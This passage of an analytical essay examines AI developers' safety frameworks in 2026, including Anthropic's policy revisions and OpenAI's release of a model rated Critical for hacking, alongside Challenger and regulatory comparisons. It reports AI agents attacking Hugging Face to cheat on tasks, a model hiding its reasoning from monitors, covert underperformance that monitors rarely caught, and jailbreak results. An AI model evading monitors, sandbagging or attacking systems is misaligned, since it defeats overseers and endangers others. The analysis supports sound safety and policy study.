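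Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first, mainly because dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after a closer look, because they had never thought a pause very likely and they valued the Risk Reports and the public goals. They also noticed that Anthropic used to start from a high standard, which it could lower if its rivals were careless, and now starts from a lower one, which it raises if its rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. Both arrangements could lead to the same safeguards in a given situation, but when nobody knows what the rivals are doing, the new one favours going ahead where the old one favoured caution.

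They thought Anthropic could have kept more unconditional commitments with little sacrifice, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals or required board approval for deploying any model above a certain capability level. The collective action problem does not seem to rule out either commitment, since neither would force the company to fall behind.

Other critics say Anthropic broke its word. Habryka recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even when it was tempted to abandon it, and several explicitly told him to hold Anthropic to it. They mentioned that the policy might change as the company learned more, but not that it depended on what competitors did. Another critic said that people had chosen careers because of the promise to pause. More broadly, Habryka objects that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if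 it can change the commitment whenever it wants.

Karnofsky accepts that it was easy to read the policy as a binding promise and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. But he had always expected a first attempt at such a policy to change dramatically, and he was surprised by how few specifics he had heard about who promised what and who relied on it.

The escape clause made Anthropic's promise conditional, and anyone could have read it. But Anthropic put the promise on the first page and the condition in a footnote, and if Habryka remembers correctly, employees described the promise without the condition. It seems fair to say that Anthropic broke an unconditional promise that many people reasonably thought it had made, though the full policy contained only a conditional one.

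### What a visible retreat is worth

One advantage of explicit rules is that outsiders can see when they change. Anthropic published version 3.0 along with its reasons for the change, and the old versions are still on its website. If its managers had only privately intended to pause, they could have dropped the intention without anyone outside knowing, and Williams and Freund would have had no texts to compare.

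The timing is evidence against them. In February 2026, Anthropic said openly that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the highest safety levels. Less than nine months later, it declared the research threshold met. It had redefined the threshold in the meantime, so the old rule might not have taken effect on exactly that day. But the restriction lasted over two years while it required difficult but feasible work, and Anthropic dropped it shortly before it might have required a halt. The developer in the model does the same when the rule is too easy to rewrite.

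Some people asked Karnofsky why Anthropic hadn't waited until it needed the escape clause. He replied that waiting wouldn't obviously have been wrong, but he considered the change urgent because the old requirements were already distorting the company's work. His answer doesn't help the case for voluntary restrictions, since it implies that a restriction can do damage well before it restrains anything.

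The consequences for Anthropic seem to have been modest. It lost some people's trust, but there is little sign that investors minded. By late October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted about $131 billion on hand. This evidence suggests that publishing a rule works well for letting outsiders know when a company changes its mind but does little to prevent the change.

Outsiders don't always notice when a company weakens a written commitment, either. When Anthropic widened its escape clause in 2024, it left the change off its changelog's list of notable differences. Anyone could have found the change by comparing the two versions, but many readers still believed in 2026 that the policy was unconditional.

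### The Challenger waivers

NASA had much stricter paperwork than any AI company, and it still flew the space shuttle Challenger with a known fault. Rubber rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's solid rocket boosters. NASA's rules required a backup for parts this critical. In late 1982 it concluded that the second ring in each joint couldn't be relied on as a backup, and in March 1983 it formally waived the requirement so that flights could continue.

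In 1985, engineers found that hot gas had burned through the main ring in one booster joint and damaged the backup ring. NASA responded with a launch constraint, a formal finding that a problem is serious enough to justify not launching. The manager of the booster project, Lawrence Mulloy, waived the constraint for six flights in a row. On 28 January 1986, a seal in a different booster joint failed in cold weather, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

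The presidential commission on the accident, led by William Rogers, found that the senior officials responsible for the launch hadn't known about the constraint or the six waivers, though both were on record. NASA had no system that made every level of management consider them.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's managers had followed the official procedure for accepting a risk, and that each safe return made the O-ring damage look more normal. She called this the normalization of deviance. When a written rule comes with an official procedure for waiving it, people can complete the paperwork correctly every time without changing their behaviour.

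AI companies face the same temptation. Each release that doesn't end in disaster makes the next exception easier to justify, even if the company was just lucky. And as at NASA, the people who want to proceed have a large say in whether the rule stops them. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

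The comparison has limits, because Mulloy's waivers left the rule in place and suspended it one flight at a time, whereas Anthropic replaced its rule openly and publicly explained why. Six waivers would have been very newsworthy in 1985 if a journalist had known about them. Publication fixes the failure that the Rogers commission found, but not the one that Vaughan described, because people can get used to exceptions they read about as easily as to ones they approve.

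### Goals and pauses without a promise

Since February 2026, Anthropic has relied more on public goals that it doesn't treat as binding. One was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks that could at least match the combined findings of the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people to report weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic graded its own work, and the goal covered only chemical and biological weapons. Still, critics can check a dated goal with a stated comparison more easily than a standard like "sufficiently minimized", and Anthropic completed this one without the threat of a pause.

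Mowshowitz interpreted Anthropic's share prospectus to mean that the company wouldn't slow down unless the whole industry did. But a month later, on 30 November 2026, its chief executive announced that it had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had also put off the main training run for its next model until at least January.

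In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), still considers a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He describes the company's measures as first steps towards following the legislation he proposes, and hopes to formalize them over time.

The pause weakens the claim that dropping the written restriction removed any chance of restraint. But with that restriction in place, critics could have asked whether Anthropic had the required safeguards before it resumed. Version 3.4 has no test for when a pause should begin or end, except in the two situations that depend on competitors. Critics therefore have to rely on what the company chooses to say about this pause, and it can resume without breaking its policy.

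## What happened when models reached a top threshold in 2026?

When Anthropic paused its releases in November 2026, it had no written condition for ending the pause. OpenAI had a written rule for the situation it faced that August, when it began to suspect that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had never placed a model at that level before, and less than four weeks later it released this one to the public as GPT-6 Astra.

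### What OpenAI had promised for Critical models

Under the framework then in force, dated April 2025, OpenAI distinguished High abilities, which make existing kinds of attack easier, from Critical ones, which create a kind of threat with no ready precedent. A model counted as Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it could find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks that use them. It also counted as Critical if it could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

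For a Critical model, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". It also promised safeguards that would sufficiently minimize the risk during development, even if it never meant to release the model.

OpenAI's promise to halt was less strict than it sounds, because OpenAI only had to halt until it had specified a standard. It had published examples of safeguards for High models but left the Critical standard blank, so it would have to write the condition for going ahead when it most wanted to go ahead. OpenAI may have seen this problem coming, since it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. In the version of Trammell's model with a rule, the developer announces beforehand that it will wait for S = 4, whereas OpenAI had announced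 that there would be a standard without specifying it.

### Which work stopped, and which continued

The first stoppages followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says that it immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let the runs resume case by case under tighter controls. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This interrupted some of Astra's training, although Astra had taken no part in the attack.

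OpenAI applied the rule on 7 August. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI paused only the internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and encrypted weights. It also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

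By 18 August, the two-week pause was over, but OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It continued with smaller training runs and tests, partly to collect evidence about how the models behaved. Many Astra projects remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

The company also described a new monitoring system. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's reasoning and actions. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimated that the system would need extra computing power equal to about 20 percent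 of the amount being monitored. Its earlier monitoring had missed many runs, a weakness that METR's reviewers also found. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the model that escaped had never been monitored.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety, and that the framework had committed it to a pause at this threshold. The rule may have had little to do with the two-week pause, though. In its September account, OpenAI said that pause began with the Hugging Face attack. It tied the stoppages it announced on 7 August directly to Astra's rating, and said both the attack and the rating had delayed the largest run.

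OpenAI never completely stopped development, so it is debatable whether it met its framework's requirement to "halt further development". In its defence, OpenAI hadn't yet concluded that Astra was Critical, and by 18 August it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements, which may count as specifying a standard. A critic could answer that continuing to train under partial controls is slowing down, which the framework didn't offer as an alternative to halting. The critic's reading of "halt" is the plainer one. But the requirement strictly applied only to models that had reached the Critical level, so OpenAI acted earlier than it had to when it responded to a suspicion.

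### From suspicion to release in 27 days

On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The model was therefore never officially rated Critical while officially lacking adequate safeguards, so the halt never clearly applied. OpenAI had restarted the large training run four days earlier, on 28 August.

The post also contains the closest thing to a published Critical standard. Safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from using Astra to develop new attacks on well-defended critical systems, and must "rapidly detect and contain" dangerous actions that the model takes on its own. OpenAI published this standard together with its finding that Astra met it, so nobody outside the company could have objected to it in advance. The wording is about as vague as "sufficiently minimized". The forum post *OpenAI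 rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had complained that the safeguards sections of the 2025 text generally didn't specify any level of assurance, and the September post has the same gap.

The evidence for the rating itself is much more specific. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, describes tests in which experts had Astra attack real software and supervised it without giving it any ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a widely used browser and run commands on the computer running it. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

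The security company Irregular, which tested Astra separately, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous top model, had solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have cited these failures as a reason to declare the model only High, but it didn't. That counts against the worry that developers will understate a model's capabilities when reaching a threshold would delay them, though only weakly, because the delay in this case turned out to be a few weeks.

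On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every run they completed. The tests had safeguards off and no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The institute concluded that the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

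### How good were the safeguards?

The table gives some of the system card's main comparisons between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did better in the first five rows. The last three rows concern how easily people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. Higher figures are worse in those three rows.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
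|---|---|---|
| Refused jailbreaks asking for help with hacking | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Refused jailbreaks in the most severe biological category | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Tried to get around a warning or barrier at work | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked planted targets outside its assigned hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused unauthorized or harmful outcomes in office tasks, with the usual instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |
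| Shaped its written reasoning as told (medium-length reasoning) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Shaped its written reasoning as told (UK AI Security Institute) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem solved without written reasoning (UK AI Security Institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The refusal figures come from a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that other AI models wrote to get past OpenAI's models. For hacking, the 95 percent confidence intervals are roughly 54 to 64 for Sol and 88 to 94 for Astra, so chance can't explain the gap. The choice of prompts can explain part of it. OpenAI points out that the attacking models designed the prompts to defeat earlier models, which lowers those models' scores. Half of the prompts also came from attacking models that had helped to train Astra. The other half came from one that Astra hadn't trained against, which is a fairer test, but the published score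 combines the two halves.

By this measure, the share of hacking jailbreaks that succeed fell nearly fivefold, from 41 percent to 8.5 percent. As with the imaginary chatbot company at the start, the public would be safer, all else being equal, unless a successful jailbreak of Astra were about five times as dangerous as one of Sol. Astra solved two and a half times as many of Irregular's challenges, which might suggest that it isn't. But neither ratio measures harm, and a few attacks that no earlier model could have managed may matter more than all the rest. The jailbreak test also leaves out the filters that OpenAI adds in its products, which should stop some of the jailbreaks that get past the model.

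OpenAI also had four private companies attack the whole system, and none found a jailbreak that met its severity criteria. Seven months earlier, hired testers had found six universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.3-Codex, so this looks like progress. In its own searches, OpenAI did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help write attacks, and it added countermeasures before the release.

With the standard safeguards, Astra completed only 2.4 percent of requests for a working demonstration of an attack, compared with 92 percent for vetted security professionals in a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI opened that programme gradually, so most people who could buy Astra in September couldn't easily use the ability that had made it Critical.

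The results on misalignment are encouraging, with some reservations. The planted targets imitated the situation that had led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, in which agents faced very hard hacking problems and could cheat by attacking the surrounding system. Sol cheated this way more than half the time, while Astra never did, even though OpenAI hadn't trained it on such traps. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the card that seeing no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

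### The risks that OpenAI reported

The system card's most worrying finding concerns monitoring, one of the safeguards that justified the release. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of cases, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra trying to underperform covertly. The framework uses tests of dangerous abilities to determine which safeguards are required, so this weakness also affects how well the framework's rule works.

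Astra sometimes hid its reasoning without being told to. In one experiment, OpenAI told the model to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, and in some successful attacks it wrote none. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide long, complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the danger seems largest for harmful acts that need little thought.

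The UK AI Security Institute found much the same before the release. It measured how hard a maths problem Astra could solve half the time without written reasoning, rating difficulty in minutes, which usually means the time a person would need. Astra's result was more than eight times Sol's, though the institute warned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data. Monitors have less to read when a model can do more without writing out its reasoning. In long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80 percent of the summaries of Astra's reasoning that users normally receive were missing, which could make it harder for outsiders to monitor the model.

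The institute didn't test whether Astra actually escapes monitoring, and made no claim about how well people can monitor it overall. It had little time and couldn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent, which are the most relevant for a model that attacks networks. OpenAI had delayed the release for its own safeguards but didn't wait for these tests.

The weaker monitoring also casts some doubt on one of the favourable results. OpenAI ran Astra on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks in simulation, read the chain of thought, and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with Sol. If Astra's reasoning reveals less of its misbehaviour, OpenAI may have missed some of it, and the real improvement may be smaller. The tests with planted targets don't have this problem, because they relied on what the model did.

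The 2025 framework had anticipated models that undermine their safeguards. For a High or Critical model with this ability or tendency, OpenAI listed as a "potential response" that its case for the safeguards must be "robust to the discovered capability and/or propensity". OpenAI defended the release mainly by arguing that Astra rarely misbehaves unless someone tells it to, which addresses its tendency more than its ability. Monitoring the model's actions is the better defence, and the monitors did well in most of these tests. But one monitor missed a carefully disguised act of sabotage, and the company's production monitor caught almost none of the deliberate underperformance on the knowledge test.

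### The missing rewrite

In August, OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" its framework to cover training and deployment together. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite, prompted by models nearing the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023. The company had meant to update the framework before any model reached Critical. When it announced on 1 September that a model had reached that level, the words "Preparedness Framework" in *Path to Astra* still linked to its April 2025 announcement.

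OpenAI apparently hadn't published the new version of its framework by late November. Its *Safety* page listed a monitoring tool, a revised description of how its models should behave and several system cards between 7 October and 9 November, but no framework. On 18 November, the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which deals with safeguards in research, internal use and public release. The rewrite was meant to cover these topics, but the title doesn't present the document as a replacement. By December, OpenAI had rated two models Critical and seems to have had only the old version to apply to them.

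It isn't clear who applied the text either. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI made one new promise in the Astra system card. It won't accept further deterioration in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. This has the form of an if-then commitment, but it has the same gap as the old Critical rule because OpenAI doesn't give a figure for the limit.

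### Astra as a restriction and as a licence

Supporters of written rules can point to the sacrifices OpenAI made. It delayed its largest training run, used a lot of computing power on monitoring, and kept Astra's most dangerous abilities from most customers. It also told the public about its suspicion within a day. Because the Critical level had a published definition, people outside the company understood what the announcement meant and could ask what came next. Sam Altman himself linked OpenAI's actions to its earlier statements. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety.

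An opponent can argue that the framework served as permission to release Astra. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended the release and its leadership approved it, so the company that wanted to sell the model also decided that it could. OpenAI wrote the standard last, when it knew what its safeguards could do. It then announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient "for release under our Preparedness Framework", using a rule about when to halt as a reason to proceed. Astra was harder to monitor than the model before it, but someone who knew only that it had passed wouldn't guess this.

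I would give the supporter the better case on disclosure and the opponent the better case on the standard.

OpenAI published results that critics can use against it, including those on monitoring. But a standard written after the results are known can do little to hold back a model the company already considers ready.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had faced a similar decision in April 2026 with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Citing a leap in hacking ability, it restricted the model to selected organizations, which used it to secure their own software in a programme called Project Glasswing. That June, the research organization Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found that the model was much better at exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was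 unclear.

Anthropic's policy doesn't seem to have required the restriction, so the company appears to have held the model back by choice. The firm commitments left in the policy that spring covered automated research and protections against chemical and biological weapons, but not hacking.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. As it explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), if a request looked dangerous, safeguards sent it to a weaker model that could do less harm. The full model answered ordinary questions.

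This episode is awkward for both sides. Opponents of written rules fear that managers will treat the rule as their only limit, but here a company held back a model over a danger that its rule didn't cover. Supporters have to explain why a company needs a rule if it will show this much restraint without one. They can answer that Anthropic never had to publish a condition for lifting the restriction. When it released Fable 5 about two months later, outsiders could examine the new safeguards but couldn't compare them with anything the company had promised in April. Anthropic had improved a safeguard and put a stronger model on sale, which is the pattern of risk compensation, although it was open about both.

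The restriction without a rule also lasted longer (about two months) than the delay under OpenAI's rule (27 days). This doesn't show that rules shorten delays, because Mythos Preview was already in use by selected customers, while Astra was still in development when OpenAI raised the alarm. OpenAI could also build on several months of work on filters against hacking.

By August, the two companies had partly swapped roles. OpenAI was slowing Astra down, while Anthropic, according to Axios, said its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Anthropic's position came close to treating the safeguards purely as a licence to continue.

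### Doubts among the staff

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

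"Many" could mean a few dozen people or half the staff, and employees who talk to journalists may be more worried than their colleagues. Still, the report is some evidence against the idea that a published rule eases people's consciences. OpenAI's staff had watched Astra pass less than three months earlier, yet many were evidently not reassured about its successors. Whether the executives who approve releases share these doubts is a separate and more important question.

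Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the rule for Critical models would still apply to models used only internally. This is one of the framework's better features, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models that no customer had ever used.

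### What would have happened without a rule?

The restrictive and permissive readings of Astra differ mainly over what OpenAI would have done without a framework, and the published record isn't enough to determine that. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it hasn't given the original release date. It's also unclear how much of the improvement in refusals came after 7 August, since much of it came from training methods the company may already have been using. The Hugging Face attack would probably have led to tighter security even without the framework, and California's law gave OpenAI another reason to follow whatever it had published.

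Everything OpenAI has published is consistent with the framework having either delayed Astra's release or brought it forward. Without the framework, OpenAI might have released Astra in mid-August with weaker filters and no monitoring of customers' agents. If so, the rule delayed the release by a few weeks and led to much better safeguards. Alternatively, executives shaken by the attack might have waited until the UK AI Security Institute had finished testing Astra as an agent. In that case, the rule brought the release forward by giving them a condition they could meet sooner.

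It is also unclear what would have happened if Anthropic had had a written threshold for hacking. The threshold might have kept Mythos Preview's successor off the market until the model met a stricter standard than the one Anthropic settled on privately. It might also have specified a filter that Anthropic could have built by May.

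## Can a rule restrain developers without licensing them?

OpenAI could have avoided some of the criticism of Astra's release by, for example, writing the Critical standard in advance and letting someone else decide whether Astra met it. Researchers, companies and politicians have proposed several changes like these, which would keep a rule public and checkable but make it harder to use as permission. All of them have drawbacks, and a few create a new kind of permission.

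### Necessary but not sufficient

The simplest change is to reword the rule. A company can promise not to deploy a model without certain safeguards, and add that having them doesn't settle whether it will deploy. The addition makes it harder to mistake the restriction for permission, and allows for objections to deployment even after the safeguards are in place.

The company loses some certainty, which weakens its incentive to build the safeguard. Suppose that in the version of Trammell's model with a rule, meeting the condition at S = 4 leads to release only half the time. The last step, from S = 3.9 to S = 4, then raises the developer's expected payoff by about 0.18 instead of 0.34. The new sentence is also easy to ignore, because a company that only reserves the right to hold a model back doesn't break its word by releasing it. The company needs to commit to making a second decision and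 recording who objected.

### Publishing the remaining risk

Readers can't tell from a pass how much danger is left. A company can inform them by publishing its estimate of the remaining risk and its reasons for accepting that risk, as Anthropic now does in its Risk Reports. Anthropic publishes these every three to six months rather than with every release, but it must also analyse the risks of any significantly more capable model it deploys publicly. It has promised to keep its practices consistent with the safeguards it describes, or to report the differences, so readers can check each report against the next.

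A duty to publish the remaining risk and explain why the benefits justify it would directly address the worry about false reassurance, since a reader told that a company puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent is unlikely to think the model is harmless. But the company could treat the explanation as permission to take the risk, much as parents in Haifa seemed to treat a day-care fine as permission to pick up their children late. A frank estimate would also help anyone suing the company after an accident, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. And the company would weigh the benefits against the risks itself, although other people bear most of the risk. The duty also doesn't settle how low the remaining risk must be.

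### Admitting a gap

Anthropic lists its own plans next to its recommendations for the whole industry, and in doing so admits a gap between what it thinks safety requires and what it promises to do. The gap is small for known chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic expects to meet the recommended standard continuously but does not guarantee it.

The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it promises is much wider for AI that automates research. Anthropic recommends that a developer at this threshold make a strong argument that its models won't significantly help even users backed by leading states to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself promises to complete tasks such as ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' behaviour, but it doesn't promise to reach a particular level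 of safety. Anthropic declared this threshold met in November, so the gap already exists in practice.

The admission informs people who might otherwise have assumed that Anthropic's promises were enough. Legislators could use the recommendations as a first draft of a law, and Anthropic encourages something similar. It thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate.

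The admission could also make the gap seem normal, because Anthropic gives no date for closing it and readers may see the same shortfall in several Risk Reports. NASA's managers came to accept damaged O-rings in a similar way. Rivals may also copy the lower standard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that Anthropic is leading a race to a "top" that he considers "woefully inadequate".

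Nobody has measured either effect. Most of the public has probably never seen the table, so the people who could get used to it are mainly legislators, rival developers and Anthropic's own staff. So far the admission seems to have informed them more than it has dulled their concern. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that, nine months after the admission was published, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". A dated list of what Anthropic would still have to do to meet its own recommendations would make the gap harder to get used to.

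### Separating the tester from the seller

None of these changes helps much if the company distorts the measurements. One remedy is independent measurement, and a study of pollution audits provides good evidence for it. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported figures just under the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment in which some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. These auditors were paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

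AI developers have taken a partial step by admitting embedded assessors. For formal reviews of its Risk Reports, Anthropic excludes organizations that have a financial interest in it or depend entirely on companies like it. But the reviewers receive a report at about the same time as Anthropic's board does and have 30 days to comment, so Anthropic can act before they finish. It says it will try to arrange for the review to come before it acts.

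Independent testing takes time and scarce expertise, and companies have to share secrets with the testers. The UK AI Security Institute ran out of time when testing Astra. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Axios that companies' commercial incentives would create pressure to rush any pre-release check. She would prefer regular assessments of each company's most capable models, perhaps every quarter (Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026)). No launch would then depend on a particular assessment, but a company could train and release a new model between assessments.

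### Approval by an outside body

An outside body could also make the decision itself. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug runs trials, submits the data and waits for the Food and Drug Administration to approve it. For AI, the application would be a safety case, which *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines as a "structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The scope would limit what an approval permits. For example, a developer whose argument covers only a chatbot couldn't use the approval to sell the same model as an agent that operates computers.

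Requiring outside approval answers the objection that companies judge their own cases. It also makes a phrase like "sufficiently minimized" less troubling, because someone with no financial stake would apply it.

Trammell's model suggests that an approver needs the power to demand changes as well as to reject proposals. Suppose S = 4 and the developer, with k = 1, wants C = 3. A regulator that values life without the system more highly, at k = 2, would prefer C = 4 − 2 = 2, where the probability of survival is 0.61 instead of 0.47. But if the regulator can only accept or reject the developer's proposal, and rejection means staying at C = 1, it will accept C = 3, because it values that outcome at 2.36 and the current one at 2.34. A regulator that can demand changes would get C = 2.

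Requiring official approval delays deployment. In 1973, Peltzman argued that a 1962 law requiring proof that new drugs work had greatly reduced the number introduced and left patients worse off overall. Official approval is also the strongest form of licence, because a company can tell its critics that the government agreed.

AI developers may also be unable to produce the evidence. *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety*, a forum post, considers what it would take to bring existential risk down to 0.25 percent. Even on very optimistic assumptions, a developer would need evidence 13 times as likely to appear if its model were safe as if it weren't. (This implies a starting risk of about 3 percent.) A developer might well have a model that is 80 percent likely to be safe and be unable to show that the chance is any higher. An agency with a strict standard might then approve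 nothing, while one that relaxed its standard would be endorsing risks it couldn't rule out.

### Amodei's plan for government power

In June 2026, Dario Amodei called for the government to be able to "block or deter" dangerous deployments (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). His November plan would let the government block the training and internal use of frontier models as well as their release. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training such a model or using it internally, submit to testing by government agencies or testers licensed by those agencies, and admit embedded evaluators.

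Amodei also wants an agency to stop models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describes the combination as close to a licence to train. It is in effect an if-then commitment that the government enforces, so a developer couldn't drop it when it became inconvenient. But a developer with matching safeguards could claim official permission to go ahead.

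Amodei would limit that permission by keeping companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the law. The U.S. Supreme Court has ruled both ways on whether federal approval of a product protects its maker from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that approval of a medical device blocked an injured patient's lawsuit under state law. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let a patient sue over the warnings on an approved drug. When patients can still sue, a company has a reason to worry about dangers the regulator missed.

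Some critics would rather not tie restraint to safeguards at all. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that developers disclose how they use their computing power, that an independent auditor check the figures, and that a cap limit the share spent on making models more capable. Their example company cuts this share from 64 percent to 19. They estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI by about a year, which they think is probably too short. In Trammell's model, the cap would slow the growth of C, and better safeguards wouldn't loosen it. Amodei considered such a cap in September but now prefers thresholds because, unlike a cap, they reward developers for making models safer.

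He also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. An evaluator with access to the company's records could check compliance from two dates, without judging any safeguard. Someone would still have to decide which models count as much more capable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the longer period would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day version by about two weeks.

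### The charge of regulatory capture

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he had explained the charge in August. He argued that Anthropic uses fear of AI to get strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and open-source competitors. He also predicted long queues for approval and an advantage for China.

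Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones, for example by exempting developers below a certain revenue. Start-ups say such exemptions don't spare them much of the burden, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Kahn concedes that big restaurant chains find food regulations easier to follow than small restaurants do, but points out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

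In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) distrusts Amodei for nearly the opposite reason. He wants AI companies regulated, but not at a pace set by the head of the company that is winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

Anthropic's interests are a good reason to examine the plan closely, but they don't show who would gain from it. The waiting period would hurt the leading developer most, because it has the strongest models to hold back and its rivals could use the time to catch up. But the safeguards required at each threshold could have the effect Sacks fears. Anthropic has already paid for many of them, while a company that reached the threshold later would have to buy them before it had earned anything from its model. Legislators could reduce this advantage by letting smaller developers use testing services and filters funded by the government or the leading companies.

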